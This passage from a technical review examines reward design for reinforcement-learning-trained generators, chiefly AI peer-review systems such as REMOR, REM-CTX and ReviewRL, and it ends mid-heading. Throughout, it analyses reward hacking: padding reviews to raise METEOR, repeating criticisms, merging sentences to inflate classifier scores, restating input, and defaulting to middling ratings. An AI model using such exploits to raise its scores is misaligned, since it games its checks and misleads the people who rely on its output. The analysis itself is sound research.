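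Scialom and colleagues also mixed imitation into all their reinforcement learning, yet readability collapsed when ROUGE-L was the only reward, so mixing is not a reliable safeguard. They don't state how they weighted imitation against the reward for that model, which makes the difference between the studies hard to explain. Another overlap score, ROUGE-2, fell from 17.78 to 16.30 in their study, which was a sign of the problem. In the study by Paulus and colleagues, the ROUGE-only model had a higher ROUGE-2 than the imitation model, so checking ROUGE-2 would not have revealed the problem.

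#### Rewards closer to human judgement

Scialom and colleagues got better results by adding a reward based on questions. A program blanks out each name in a sentence of the article, and a question-answering model tries to fill the blank using only the summary. The reward depends on how well the model's answers match the missing names and on the probability it assigns to the correct names. When the researchers fitted the reward weights to the human ratings from the earlier study, the summaries became more relevant with almost no loss of readability. Equal weights gave ROUGE-L more influence, and readability fell by more than a point.

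In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained a reward directly on human ratings. They first tested existing metrics against 2,500 rated summaries of 500 articles. METEOR's rank correlation with the ratings of individual summaries was 0.305, and the ROUGE scores did about the same. Raters considered only 41% of the summaries with good METEOR scores to be good. The learned reward, a small network that needed no reference summary, reached a correlation of 0.505, and raters considered about 56% of the summaries it scored as good to be good.

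Böhm and colleagues then trained the same summarizer on each reward and asked three people to rate the summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. Summaries from the learned reward averaged 2.20, and those from ROUGE-L averaged 1.75. The raters preferred the learned-reward summary for 15 articles and the ROUGE-L summary for three. The test was small, and the summarizer trained on the learned reward also had a length limit of 1.2 times the reference, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

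The ROUGE-trained summarizer here repeated content in six of the 20 summaries, compared with two for the one trained on the learned reward. It didn't produce gibberish, because reinforcement learning only taught it which sentences to select, and a separate model rewrote them. A review generator that writes every word has more ways to raise its score.

### Experiments with GRPO

These summarizers were small networks trained from scratch or nearly so. Current language models start with a much better command of English, and GRPO normally includes a KL term, so the old failures may not recur in the same form.

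IBM's experiments on speech give the most direct comparison of METEOR with other overlap scores. Elmakies and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about spoken passages, using a different reward each time. A language model wrote the reference answers.

| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.74 | 51.26 | 53.01 |
| None (supervised fine-tuning) | 40.88 | 61.50 | 64.64 |
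| BLEU | 44.90 | 64.88 | 68.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.95 | 65.44 | 59.27 |
| METEOR | 37.69 | 62.63 | 70.25 |

Training on METEOR gave the highest METEOR score of any reward tested, but also the lowest BLEU score, which was below even that of supervised fine-tuning. Compared with training on METEOR, training on BLEU lowered the METEOR score by less than two points and raised the BLEU score by more than seven. Longer answers may explain the difference, because METEOR puts most of its weight on recall, and a longer answer can raise recall while lowering the precision that BLEU measures. The published results don't include answer lengths, so this is a guess. Nobody read and rated the answers, so the experiment shows that different rewards changed the model in different ways, but not which change was better.

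#### The case for BLEU

The best evidence for overlap rewards comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used BLEU to train models to follow general instructions. It first tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers for which users had recorded a preference. With five model-written references, BLEU agreed with the users on 74.2% of the pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences agreed on 76.7%. Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed on 65.1%.

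They then trained three models with GRPO on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. In the pool these prompts came from, people wrote about 45% of the references and language models wrote the rest. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, as judged by another language model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
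| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, equal steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward gave the larger Qwen model most of the improvement it got from the reward model, and gave Llama slightly more. The random reward had almost no effect on one model and made the other worse, so GRPO alone doesn't explain the improvement. On three tests of factual accuracy, the answers from BLEU-trained models also matched or beat the answers from models trained with the reward model.

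Two co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had produced which. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. The comparison rules out a collapse like the one in the summarization experiments, but it is too small to show that the two kinds of answer are equally good.

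BLEU's advantage over supervised fine-tuning is also doubtful. Fine-tuning for one pass through the data did worse than training on BLEU for both Qwen models. But when Chang and colleagues ran both methods for the same number of steps, fine-tuning matched BLEU on Llama and beat it on both Qwen models. They point out that no comparison of the two methods can be entirely fair, since a training step isn't equivalent in the two methods. Fine-tuning needs the same references and is simpler to run.

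#### A result in the other direction

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, also trained Qwen models with GRPO on open-ended prompts. Chang worked on both projects. Here the overlap reward, ROUGE-L, made the models worse. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the average rating fell from 3.59 to 3.37 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 3.21 to 2.62 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

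One obvious difference is that Chang and colleagues deliberately avoided starting with models already trained to follow instructions, while Li and colleagues used them. Li and colleagues' references included answers from Reddit and from an older OpenAI model, and supervised fine-tuning on these did even more damage, bringing the larger model down to 2.59. By GPT-4's standard, the models already wrote better answers than they could learn to write by imitating the references.

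Li and colleagues also built PrefBERT, a small model trained on human and other ratings to judge an answer against a reference. When they used it as the reward with the same references, the larger model's average rose to 3.98. The references were therefore still useful, and some of the harm had come from the method of comparing answers with them.

### Rewards for covering the same points

A review is largely a collection of separate points, so some experiments from 2026 that rewarded matching the items in a reference are relevant. They show what can happen when a reward favours coverage, although not all of the rewards counted words.

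*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video. The score grouped synonyms together, so adding more words didn't lower it and might produce another match. The model learned to write long lists of emotions, which were hard to read and took longer to generate. To counter this, the paper multiplied the reward by a penalty for listing more emotions than the reference contained.

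The closest parallel to reviewing is *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trained a model to criticize and judge other models' answers. Part of its reward compared the generated criticisms with human ones. When the comparison used recall, the model learned to produce far too many criticisms, and its reward went up while its benchmark results got worse. The F1 score, which balances precision and recall, worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical criticisms, and its judgements became less accurate while the reward for its criticisms kept rising. The researchers then had the program that compares criticisms check for repetition first.

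A language model made the comparisons in this experiment, so word matching can't have caused the failure. METEOR weights recall heavily, which makes it closer to the first version of this reward than to the second.

Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, had more success with reports on chest X-rays. They represented each sentence as a vector that captures its meaning and ignored the order of the sentences. Their best reward used the distance from each generated sentence to the nearest reference sentence, and from each reference sentence to the nearest generated one, averaged over the two directions. Irrelevant sentences and missing findings therefore both lower the reward. This reward improved three automatic measures by an average of about 4 to 8% over the alternatives. A model could still game it by repeating the sentence with the closest match, which would lower the average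 distance. The reward also relies on the reference containing the right findings, and a reviewer has much more choice about what to say about a manuscript than a radiologist has about an X-ray.

### What separates the successes from the failures

No experiment varied all the conditions that might matter, and the studies differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can suggest explanations but can't confirm them.

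Overlap rewards helped most where the starting model was poor at the task. Raters accepted only 38% of the captions before reinforcement learning. The untrained Qwen models sometimes failed to answer at all, and one responded to a request for headlines with computer code and some Korean. Even a crude word comparison is enough to distinguish such a response from a real answer. When Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on the 1,000 hardest prompts, its score rose to 45.3. Training on 1,000 easy ones left it at 33.4, slightly below where it started.

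The summarizer in the experiment by Scialom and colleagues had much less room to improve in readability, starting at 7.07 against 7.27 for human summaries, and it lost most of that readability. But its relevance also fell, despite starting well below the human level, so room to improve isn't enough by itself to produce a gain.

The reference has to be better than what the model would write anyway, which was true for Chang and colleagues but apparently not for Li and colleagues. Further gains in quality may matter less than expected. References from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly weak model, led to a benchmark average of 41.9, and those from the much stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to 42.4.

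The length of the references mattered more. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, gave almost no improvement, with an average of 34.6. They were about 670 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while the policy could write at most 512. In the test of agreement with users, the references were also several times longer than typical answers. Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched phrases hide the differences between answers.

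The results may depend partly on how much the reference determines what a good answer must contain. A question about a spoken passage usually has an expected answer, and a caption has to mention what is in the picture. This can't be the whole explanation, because most prompts in the BLEU experiment were writing tasks with many acceptable answers. BLEU seems to have reflected features that good answers share, such as the right language and format, along with some facts.

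**The amount of training.** In the BLEU experiment, the policy wrote 40,000 answers, eight to each of 5,000 prompts, and training on only the hardest 1,000 prompts did just as well. Li and colleagues sampled about 118,000 answers. More training gives a policy more opportunity to find text that scores well for the wrong reasons, and the repeated criticisms appeared only late in training. But neither group reported how quality changed during training on its overlap reward, so the number of samples may have had nothing to do with the difference in results.

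Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger base models, good references and better training algorithms. Li and colleagues also had better training algorithms, and larger or newer models don't remove the problem if they have little left to learn from the reward.

### Which of these conditions hold for reviews

Developers usually fine-tune a review generator on human reviews before reinforcement learning. By then it has learned the format and typical vocabulary, which are the things an overlap score can most easily teach. It mostly still needs to learn to find real flaws and judge how important they are. This is closer to Li and colleagues' situation than to Chang and colleagues'. A developer could skip the fine-tuning and let the reward teach the format, but the BLEU experiment gives little reason to expect better results that way.

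Human reviews meet the condition on length, since a generated review can be about as long as the reference, but they are less suitable in other ways. Reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different points, so much of a reference reflects which points one person chose to raise. Careless reviews would also make poor targets, especially for a model that already writes better ones.

Reviews by a strong language model might be more consistent references, since AI reviewers repeat one another more than humans do. But the policy would then learn to resemble the stronger model, including any tendency to exaggerate minor issues. Another option is to keep the human review and replace the word matching. Su and colleagues did this for part of their reward, using the trained model POLAR-7B to compare the generated review with a human-level one.

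Manuscripts are far too long to meet the condition on length. BLEU multiplies the score of a text shorter than its reference by exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the text. For a 400-word review and an 8,000-word manuscript, this factor is about six in a billion. Making the review 10% longer would multiply the factor by six, so length would decide almost every comparison within a GRPO group. METEOR has no such penalty, but its score against a manuscript rises roughly in proportion to the review's length, so it also rewards longer reviews, though less strongly.

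None of the trained models described so far was rewarded for overlap with its own source document, but some older summarizers in Böhm and colleagues' survey of earlier work were. These systems trained a new policy for each document, sometimes using ROUGE between the summary and the document as the reward, and performed far worse than systems that learned from human summaries. Training on each document separately may account for part of that gap. But a summary is supposed to repeat the main content of its source, so the reward suited their task much better than it suits reviewing.

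## Two review generators rewarded with METEOR: REMOR and REM-CTX

Taechoyotin and Acuna trained two versions of REMOR from the same starting model and data. In REMOR-U (for "uniform"), METEOR was one of nine scores with equal weights. In REMOR-H (for "human-aligned"), METEOR had 96% of the total weight. Comparing the two gives the most direct evidence so far of how rewarding METEOR affects generated reviews. For REM-CTX, their second system, they went back to equal weights.

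### REMOR's data and training

The training data was 16,800 reviews of 5,500 submissions to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, along with the full text of each paper. The base model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Human reviews don't come with written reasoning, so Taechoyotin and Acuna had Claude Sonnet 3.7 write some for each review.

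They ranked these reviews by the equal-weight reward itself and used only the top tenth, about 1,700, for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning therefore moved the model towards the reward before reinforcement learning began. The fine-tuned model averaged 2.35 on that reward, compared with 1.32 for the base model and 1.65 for all the human reviews.

GRPO then made one pass through the same 1,700 examples. The policy wrote four reviews for each, and training took 864 steps and about 100 hours on two GPUs. Each output, including the reasoning, could run to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so the policy had plenty of room to write longer reviews. Taechoyotin and Acuna left the KL coefficient, like the other settings they don't list, at the software's default.

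### The eight aspect scores

The other eight scores come from Severin, Strinzel and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between journal impact factor and the thoroughness and helpfulness of peer reviews*, who wanted to compare the content of reviews across journals. Two of them labelled 2,000 sentences by hand. Four categories describe a sentence's topic (methods, presentation, results or the importance of the work), and the other four are suggestions, examples, praise and criticism. A sentence can belong to several categories or to none. The team trained a small language model for each category to reproduce the labels. An aspect score is the share of a review's sentences that the model assigns to its category.

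Severin and colleagues give two sets of accuracy figures for their classifier. In one of them, criticism was the hardest category to recognize, with an F1 score of 0.57. Words typical of the sentences that the classifier labelled as criticism include "unclear", "confusing" and "lacks". If the classifier depends on such words, it could easily miss a politely worded objection.

A low criticism score can reflect gentle wording as well as a lack of objections. This may have happened with MARG-S, a system from *MARG* (2024) in which groups of language-model agents look for problems with a paper's experiments, clarity and impact. Its reviews are lists of about 20 comments, many of which describe what the authors did and then suggest that something more "would be beneficial". When Taechoyotin and Acuna scored MARG-S on papers from two other conferences, only 2.7% of its sentences counted as criticism,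 less than for any other system and compared with 16.1% for human reviewers.

### How METEOR got 96% of the weight

The weights for REMOR-H came from an earlier comparison of human and AI reviews. In *MAMORX*, Taechoyotin, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed 13 graduate students pairs of reviews of the same paper and asked which was better. The AI reviews came from systems including the paper's own, also called MAMORX. The students made 140 judgements on 30 papers from NeurIPS 2019 and from ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

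Taechoyotin and Acuna used 130 of these votes. They computed the nine scores for every review and looked for the weights that best predicted the winners. They used a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two competitors' scores into each one's chance of winning. Their version allowed for ties and ruled out negative weights. The fitted weights were 19.09 for METEOR, 0.33 for suggestions, 0.23 for importance, and zero for the other six scores, including criticism.

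They then rescaled the weights to add up to nine and gave every score a small minimum weight, so that each would still have some effect on training. METEOR ended up with 8.67, suggestions with 0.16, importance with 0.11 and the rest with 0.01 each.

#### Small values and large weights

Much of the gap between 19.09 and 0.33 comes from the units. A fitted weight is the predicted effect of raising a score by one point. On the suggestions score, one point separates a review with no suggestions from a review with one in every sentence, while on METEOR it separates a review that shares no words with the manuscript from one that reproduces all of it. Real reviews differ by only a few hundredths of a point on METEOR. If a METEOR difference of 0.03 predicts the same difference in votes as a suggestions difference of 0.3, METEOR's weight has to be ten times as large. The larger weight therefore doesn't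 by itself show that METEOR matters more.

Taechoyotin and Acuna also fitted the model with all nine scores on a common scale. METEOR's weight was then about eight times that of suggestions, down from 58 times. So the units explain most of the imbalance, but METEOR still predicted the votes better than any aspect score did. It had the largest weight in all six fits they report, ranging from 2.34 to 8.67 out of nine after rescaling. They chose the fit that best predicted held-out votes, with an F1 score of 0.57.

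A large weight can suit a score with small values. With a weight of 8.67, a METEOR difference of 0.03 changes the reward by 0.26, which is reasonable if METEOR stays in the range the raters saw. Reinforcement learning pushed METEOR well outside that range. MAMORX, which won most of its comparisons, averaged 0.067 on papers from the same two conferences, while REMOR-H reached 0.152. The votes cannot show whether a review gets better as METEOR rises from 0.067 to 0.152.

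### Did the raters simply prefer longer reviews?

A review's METEOR score against the manuscript rises almost in proportion to the review's length. The aspect scores are shares of sentences, so they don't rise with length in this way, and length was not among the nine scores. If the raters liked longer reviews, that preference would therefore have raised METEOR's weight in the fit. We can only infer whether they did, because Taechoyotin and Acuna publish neither word counts nor a fit that includes them.

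People sometimes reward length for its own sake. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues padded ten NeurIPS 2022 reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding information, for example by repeating headings and summaries and pasting in the reviewed paper's abstract. They then gave each of 458 experienced reviewers either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. Among the individual criteria, coverage showed the largest gap, 0.83 on a five-point scale, although the padded versions covered nothing new.

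Such padding would also have nearly tripled a review's METEOR score against the manuscript. Ratings and METEOR can therefore both rise without the review improving.

The results of the contest fit this explanation. One version of the *MAMORX* paper estimates that its system would beat a human review 93% of the time, and ranks a multi-agent system second. On Taechoyotin and Acuna's test papers, MAMORX scored 0.067 on METEOR, the multi-agent MARG-S 0.050 and human reviews 0.029. With so few systems in the contest, anything the winners had in common would have helped predict the votes, whether or not the raters cared about it.

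But the winners may also have shared more useful traits. In the user study in *MARG*, nine researchers rated reviews of papers they had uploaded. Six called the MARG-S review "way too long", yet the group's average helpfulness rating for MARG-S was one point higher on a five-point scale. They considered 71% of its comments specific, compared with 40% for a system that wrote much shorter reviews. A third system used a very simple prompt and wrote almost as many comments as MARG-S, but the researchers rated most of them bad. These raters accepted long reviews to get detail. Detailed comments mention the paper's own methods and datasets, which also raises METEOR.

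The padding effect is also too small to explain the whole result. A padded review had about a 64% chance of being rated above the original, far below 93%, though Goldberg and colleagues' raters didn't see the two versions side by side. METEOR's fitted weight probably reflects both a real preference for specific comments and some preference for length. A policy trained on METEOR could learn only to write more, which is much easier than finding something specific to say.

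Taechoyotin and Acuna conclude from the zero weight for criticism that people don't favour it, perhaps because they see it as negative. But the classifier found criticism in only 5.4% of MAMORX's sentences and 2.7% of MARG-S's. The raters may instead have liked objections that the classifier missed because they were phrased as suggestions.

### REMOR-H compared with REMOR-U

The table gives average scores for human reviews, the fine-tuned starting model and the two trained versions. The ICLR figures cover all 5,500 papers in the dataset.

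| Papers and reviewer | Criticism | Praise | Suggestions | METEOR | Equal-weight reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR: human | 0.212 | 0.129 | 0.175 | 0.026 | 1.654 | 0.285 |
| ICLR: starting model | 0.231 | 0.263 | 0.233 | 0.022 | 2.349 | 0.276 |
| ICLR: REMOR-U | 0.310 | 0.605 | 0.548 | 0.034 | 3.884 | 0.470 |
| ICLR: REMOR-H | 0.169 | 0.333 | 0.378 | 0.063 | 2.614 | 0.670 |
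| ACL and NeurIPS: human | 0.161 | 0.244 | 0.191 | 0.029 | 1.762 | 0.306 |
| ACL and NeurIPS: starting model | 0.163 | 0.187 | 0.214 | 0.047 | 1.953 | 0.478 |
| ACL and NeurIPS: REMOR-U | 0.273 | 0.466 | 0.456 | 0.068 | 3.292 | 0.731 |
| ACL and NeurIPS: REMOR-H | 0.152 | 0.333 | 0.376 | 0.152 | 2.667 | 1.438 |

On the ICLR papers, training on the fitted weights nearly tripled METEOR and reduced the share of critical sentences from 23% to 17%, below the human level. Training on equal weights raised that share to 31%. METEOR accounted for 0.546 (8.67 × 0.063) of REMOR-H's average reward of 0.670, or about 81%. On the ACL and NeurIPS papers, it accounted for 1.318 of 1.438, or about 92%.

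These weights gave the policy almost no incentive to criticize anything. In the earlier example of a 400-word review of an 8,000-word manuscript, each extra word of ordinary text raises METEOR by about 0.00009 and the fitted reward by about 0.00076. If 23% of the sentences contain criticism, removing all of it lowers the reward by 0.0023, which three extra words would make up. Suggestions have a higher weight, but 80 extra words would make up for removing all of them from a typical REMOR-H review.

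Under equal weights, METEOR had little influence, supplying less than 1% of REMOR-U's reward on the ICLR papers. Doubling the length of the same review would add about 0.035 to the reward, while getting one more category into one sentence of a 20-sentence review adds 0.05.

#### Longer and more repetitive reviews

Although a smaller share of their sentences are critical, REMOR-H's reviews would contain more criticism in total than the starting model's if they were twice as long.

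REMOR-H's reviews were probably much longer than REMOR-U's. In the earlier example, a passage copied from the manuscript scored 58% higher than an ordinary review of the same length. REMOR-H scored 85% higher than REMOR-U on the ICLR papers and more than twice as high on the others. If REMOR-U's reviews matched the manuscript about as well as the ordinary review in that example, even pure copying couldn't have produced gaps that large unless REMOR-H's reviews were also longer.

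This agrees with what Taechoyotin and Acuna saw when they read the reviews. They found REMOR-H's reviews too long, redundant, and hard to understand as a whole, although the individual comments were similar to REMOR-U's. They suspected that an excessive focus on METEOR caused this. They described REMOR-U's comments as direct and concise, and judged REMOR-U the better model.

One of the REMOR-H reviews that Taechoyotin and Acuna print is of a paper on saliency maps, which show which parts of an image influenced a model's decision. The excerpt uses the word "interesting" four times and asks twice, in nearly the same words, for a comparison with other ways of evaluating saliency. The human reviewer of the same paper objected that a method can pass the usual sanity checks and still fail to explain the model's decision, and asked for a test on images with several classes. Taechoyotin and Acuna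 chose this pair because the REMOR-H review had a high fitted reward and the human review a low one, so it can't show how often such contrasts occur.

It is also only the developers' own reading. They don't report how many reviews they read or whether they knew which model wrote each one, and they say that experts should do a blinded evaluation.

The two versions also differed in more than METEOR. REMOR-H got almost no reward for criticism, examples or comments on the results, and this alone might have made its reviews worse. But with so little reward for these things, the policy would probably have stayed close to the starting model in those respects. That wouldn't explain why METEOR nearly tripled or why the reviews became long and repetitive, whereas the METEOR formula predicts both. The evidence against a heavy METEOR weight is therefore fairly good, though nobody has measured how much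 worse the reviews were.

### What "twice the reward of human reviews" means

Taechoyotin and Acuna report that both versions of REMOR earn more than twice the average reward of human reviews. On the ICLR papers, each version earns about 2.35 times the human average on the reward it was trained on.

For REMOR-H, the claim is mostly about shared words. The ratio rises to 4.7 on the ACL and NeurIPS papers, where REMOR-H also has nearly twice the fitted reward of REMOR-U. The developers preferred REMOR-U, so by their judgement the fitted reward ranked the two versions in the wrong order.

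Each aspect score in the equal-weight reward is the share of sentences that fall into that category, so the eight scores add up to the average number of categories per sentence. This average is about 1.6 for human ICLR reviews and about 3.85 for REMOR-U. The figures that Severin and colleagues give for 10,000 biomedical journal reviews add up to 1.8. REMOR-U's sentences therefore fall into more than twice as many categories as human sentences do, though they aren't necessarily twice as useful.

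For example, one high-scoring REMOR-U review has a sentence that calls the theoretical results in one section interesting, criticizes them as hard to follow because some terms are unexplained, and mentions a theorem. That sentence could count as a comment on results, praise, criticism, a comment on presentation and an example, all at once.

A policy could raise its score just by joining sentences. Suppose a review consists of these three:

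> The paper is well written. Section 3 is unclear. Please define the loss function.

Suppose the classifiers label the first sentence as praise and presentation, the second as criticism, presentation and example, and the third as suggestion and presentation. The three sentences then have seven labels, or 2.33 per sentence. If the policy instead writes "The paper is well written, but Section 3 is unclear, so please define the loss function", that single sentence could have all five different labels and score 5, which more than doubles the reward without telling the author anything new.

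The reward also gives praise the same weight as criticism. Taechoyotin and Acuna began by complaining that AI reviews praise papers too much, yet the classifier found praise in 60% of REMOR-U's sentences on the ICLR papers, compared with 13% of human sentences. Praise accounted for 22% of the increase in reward between the starting model and REMOR-U, and criticism for 5%.

About 30% of the gap between human reviews and REMOR-U existed before reinforcement learning. Choosing training reviews by their reward may also have favoured short ones, since a review of three or four sentences can more easily have a very high average. That would explain why the starting model scored lower on METEOR than human reviewers did on the ICLR papers.

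The comparison also favours REMOR because its developers compared reviews using the training reward, which human reviewers and the other systems weren't trying to raise. The ICLR averages also include the papers used for training, which could be as many as 1,700 of the 5,500. The ACL and NeurIPS papers are a fairer test of whether training carries over to new papers. REMOR-U's equal-weight reward on them was 1.87 times the human average, which shows that most of the gain in the score does carry over. However, these papers don't provide independent evidence for the fitted weights, because the votes used to fit those weights came from papers at the same conferences.

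The training did make the scores more consistent. Some human reviews scored about as high as REMOR-U's best, but many scored much lower, while few of REMOR-U's did. An editor might value that consistency if the score measured something they cared about.

### REM-CTX

REM-CTX differs from REMOR in several ways. Taechoyotin and Acuna used Qwen3-8B and describe no supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. The model received the manuscript, descriptions of the figures written by Claude Sonnet 4, and an assessment of the paper's novelty. Language models produced this assessment by searching a database of publications for similar work, comparing the results with the manuscript and summarizing the findings.

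The reward was an equally weighted sum of the same nine scores and three additional rewards, for using the figure descriptions, using the novelty assessment, and writing out reasoning before the review. Training ran for seven passes through the data, by which time performance had levelled off.

REM-CTX had the highest total across the nine scores of all the systems compared, including four that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model. Again, that total was part of the training reward, and no outside raters judged the reviews. The dataset had 234 papers (130 from computer science, 80 from biology and 24 from physics). Taechoyotin and Acuna call it the evaluation dataset but don't describe a separate training set, so REM-CTX may have been tested on papers it had trained on.

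#### The correspondence rewards

The rewards for using the figure descriptions and the novelty assessment are called correspondence rewards. A classifier judges whether each sentence of the review is relevant to the extra material, and whether it is consistent with it. The reward is then

correspondence = relevant sentences that are consistent / all relevant sentences

If no sentence is relevant, the reward is zero. This pushes the policy to mention the material and to avoid contradicting it.

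This reward doesn't encourage the policy to say much. If a review's only comment on the figures is "Figure 2 shows the accuracy of the four models," and this agrees with the description, the review scores 1/1, the maximum. A review that makes six comments on the figures, one of which conflicts with the description, scores 5/6, or 0.83, even if the conflicting comment identifies a mislabelled axis. Adding comments to the first review could only lower its score or leave it unchanged.

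The formula also rewards agreement with Claude's reading of the figures and with the novelty assessment, even when these are wrong. If Claude misreads a figure, the policy loses reward for reading it correctly. If the search misses an important earlier paper, the novelty assessment may describe the work as original, and the policy will lose reward for saying otherwise. The classifiers add further errors, with weighted F1 scores of 0.69 for figures and 0.66 for novelty.

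REM-CTX doesn't seem to have fully exploited this loophole. Its average scores were 0.60 for figures and 0.56 for novelty, whereas a policy that reliably wrote one safe sentence about each would score much closer to 1.

To find out what each reward contributed, Taechoyotin and Acuna compared four variants:

| Correspondence rewards | Figure correspondence | Novelty correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.56 |
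| Figures only | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Novelty only | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The REM-CTX paper concludes that each reward improves the score it targets, but its results give this little support. The figure reward may have helped a little, since it raised figure correspondence by 0.02 with or without the novelty reward. But the novelty reward raised figure correspondence by 0.04. Novelty correspondence was highest with neither reward, and adding the novelty reward alone lowered it from 0.58 to 0.52. All these differences are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them.

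It's also unclear whether the experiment varied the rewards or the input. The variants are first described as trained under identical conditions with different rewards, but the ablation is then described as only removing the extra material from the input, without retraining. If the second description is right, the table shows how one trained model responds to different inputs and can't separate the effects of the rewards.

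#### Restating the input

Untrained Qwen3-8B got its relatively high METEOR score by restating its input. It also had a higher novelty correspondence than REM-CTX, probably for the same reason, since a sentence that restates an assessment is unlikely to conflict with it. Restatement would raise both rewards, so a developer who combined them could not rely on either to discourage it.

Taechoyotin and Acuna noticed that Qwen3-8B's reviews read much like the reasoning that REM-CTX writes before its reviews, which is mostly summary, with some general strengths and weaknesses. When they scored REM-CTX's reasoning together with its review, its correspondence scores matched or exceeded those of Qwen3-8B. REM-CTX appears to summarize the material in its reasoning and then write a more critical review. They also found its final reviews more concise than Qwen3-8B's, so giving METEOR an equal weight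 in training didn't produce the long reviews they had seen with REMOR-H.

#### The fall in criticism

Criticism was the only one of the nine scores that fell during REM-CTX's training, while METEOR rose. METEOR is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall, despite the resemblance to the trade-off in REMOR-H. All nine scores had equal weights, and METEOR's values were only about a tenth of the others'. Criticism had also risen in REMOR-U, whose reward used the same nine scores with the same weights.

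Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest that training made the reviews less critical because this improved their agreement with the novelty assessment, since the two scores were negatively correlated during training. This is plausible because the reward penalizes disagreement, but they calculated the correlations over only seven passes through the data. Any score that falls steadily will correlate negatively with any score that rises steadily, whether or not one affects the other. Taechoyotin and Acuna also report that adding the correspondence rewards preserved all the quality scores, which would be surprising if those rewards had reduced criticism.

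Praise is another candidate. It earned as much reward as criticism, and it may have been easier for a model that hadn't first been trained on human reviews to produce. The published curves can't settle this because they are standardized. They show that criticism fell, but not whether it fell by 1% or by half.

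## Choosing a different reward for reviews, and how each can be gamed

Several developers have trained review generators without METEOR, instead rewarding agreement with human ratings, the verdict of another model, checklists, closeness in meaning to a human review, or mixtures of these. All of these are proxies, and a policy can raise each of them without writing better reviews, but most at least don't rise with every added word.

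### Agreement with human ratings

Conference reviewers usually give a paper a numerical rating, so a program can compare a generated rating with theirs. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, used this reward:

rating reward = exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²)

Here s is the average human rating, ŝ is the policy's rating, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the difference between them grows. With σ = 1, the reward is 0.88 for an error of half a point, 0.61 for one point and 0.14 for two points.

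This formula doesn't include the review's text. A policy could make the same vague criticisms of every paper and still earn the maximum by getting the ratings right. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded only ratings and format, the reviews were generic and lacked depth and practical advice.

A policy can also earn a fairly high reward for its ratings without reading the paper. Many papers in the training data had average ratings between 5 and 6, so with σ at 1, a policy that always answered 6 would earn at least 0.61 on each of them. When Zeng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, the policy did something similar and rated most papers around 6. They attribute this to the base model's tendency to overrate papers, which left little useful signal for training. Using fewer papers with middling ratings helped only partly. When they also fine-tuned the model first, it used the whole scale.

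*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) included a more lenient rating score, 1 − error/9, which gives 0.89 for an error of one point and 0.78 for an error of two. The trained model scored 0.88 on average, which means its average error was about 1.1 points. The human ratings of the test papers averaged 5.3, so a policy that always answered 5 might have scored nearly as well.

Still, a longer review doesn't earn a higher rating reward. Ratings also help an editor sort submissions, though even a well-calibrated rating is much less useful to an author. On 472 ICLR 2025 papers, the rank correlation between ReviewRL's ratings and the human averages was 0.63, up from 0.34 after fine-tuning alone.

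### Another model as judge

ReviewRL's full reward adds a judge, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The judge compares the generated review with a reference review on accuracy, completeness, detail, constructiveness and similar qualities, and returns 1 if it prefers the generated one and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

rule reward = α × rating reward − β × missing parts, kept between 0 and 1

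final reward = 0.5 × rule reward + 0.5 × judge's verdict

The missing parts are required elements of the output, such as the reasoning block before the review. For many papers, the reference was another model's summary of several human reviews, so the reward depends less on which points one reviewer happened to raise.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from a different developer, rated the finished reviews from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, four of which are in the table. ReviewRL normally receives related papers from an automatic search, and the last row shows its ratings without them.

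| Version | Correct claims | No invented claims | Depth | Practical advice | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.18 | 4.15 | 3.99 | 3.97 | 4.06 |
| Rule reward only | 4.17 | 4.18 | 3.96 | 3.90 | 4.04 |
| Full reward | 4.52 | 4.62 | 4.18 | 4.12 | 4.33 |
| Full reward, no related papers | 4.35 | 4.35 | 4.04 | 4.03 | 4.16 |

Reinforcement learning on the rule reward left the reviews no better than fine-tuning had, so the judge seems to account for the improvement.

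#### What a second judge can show

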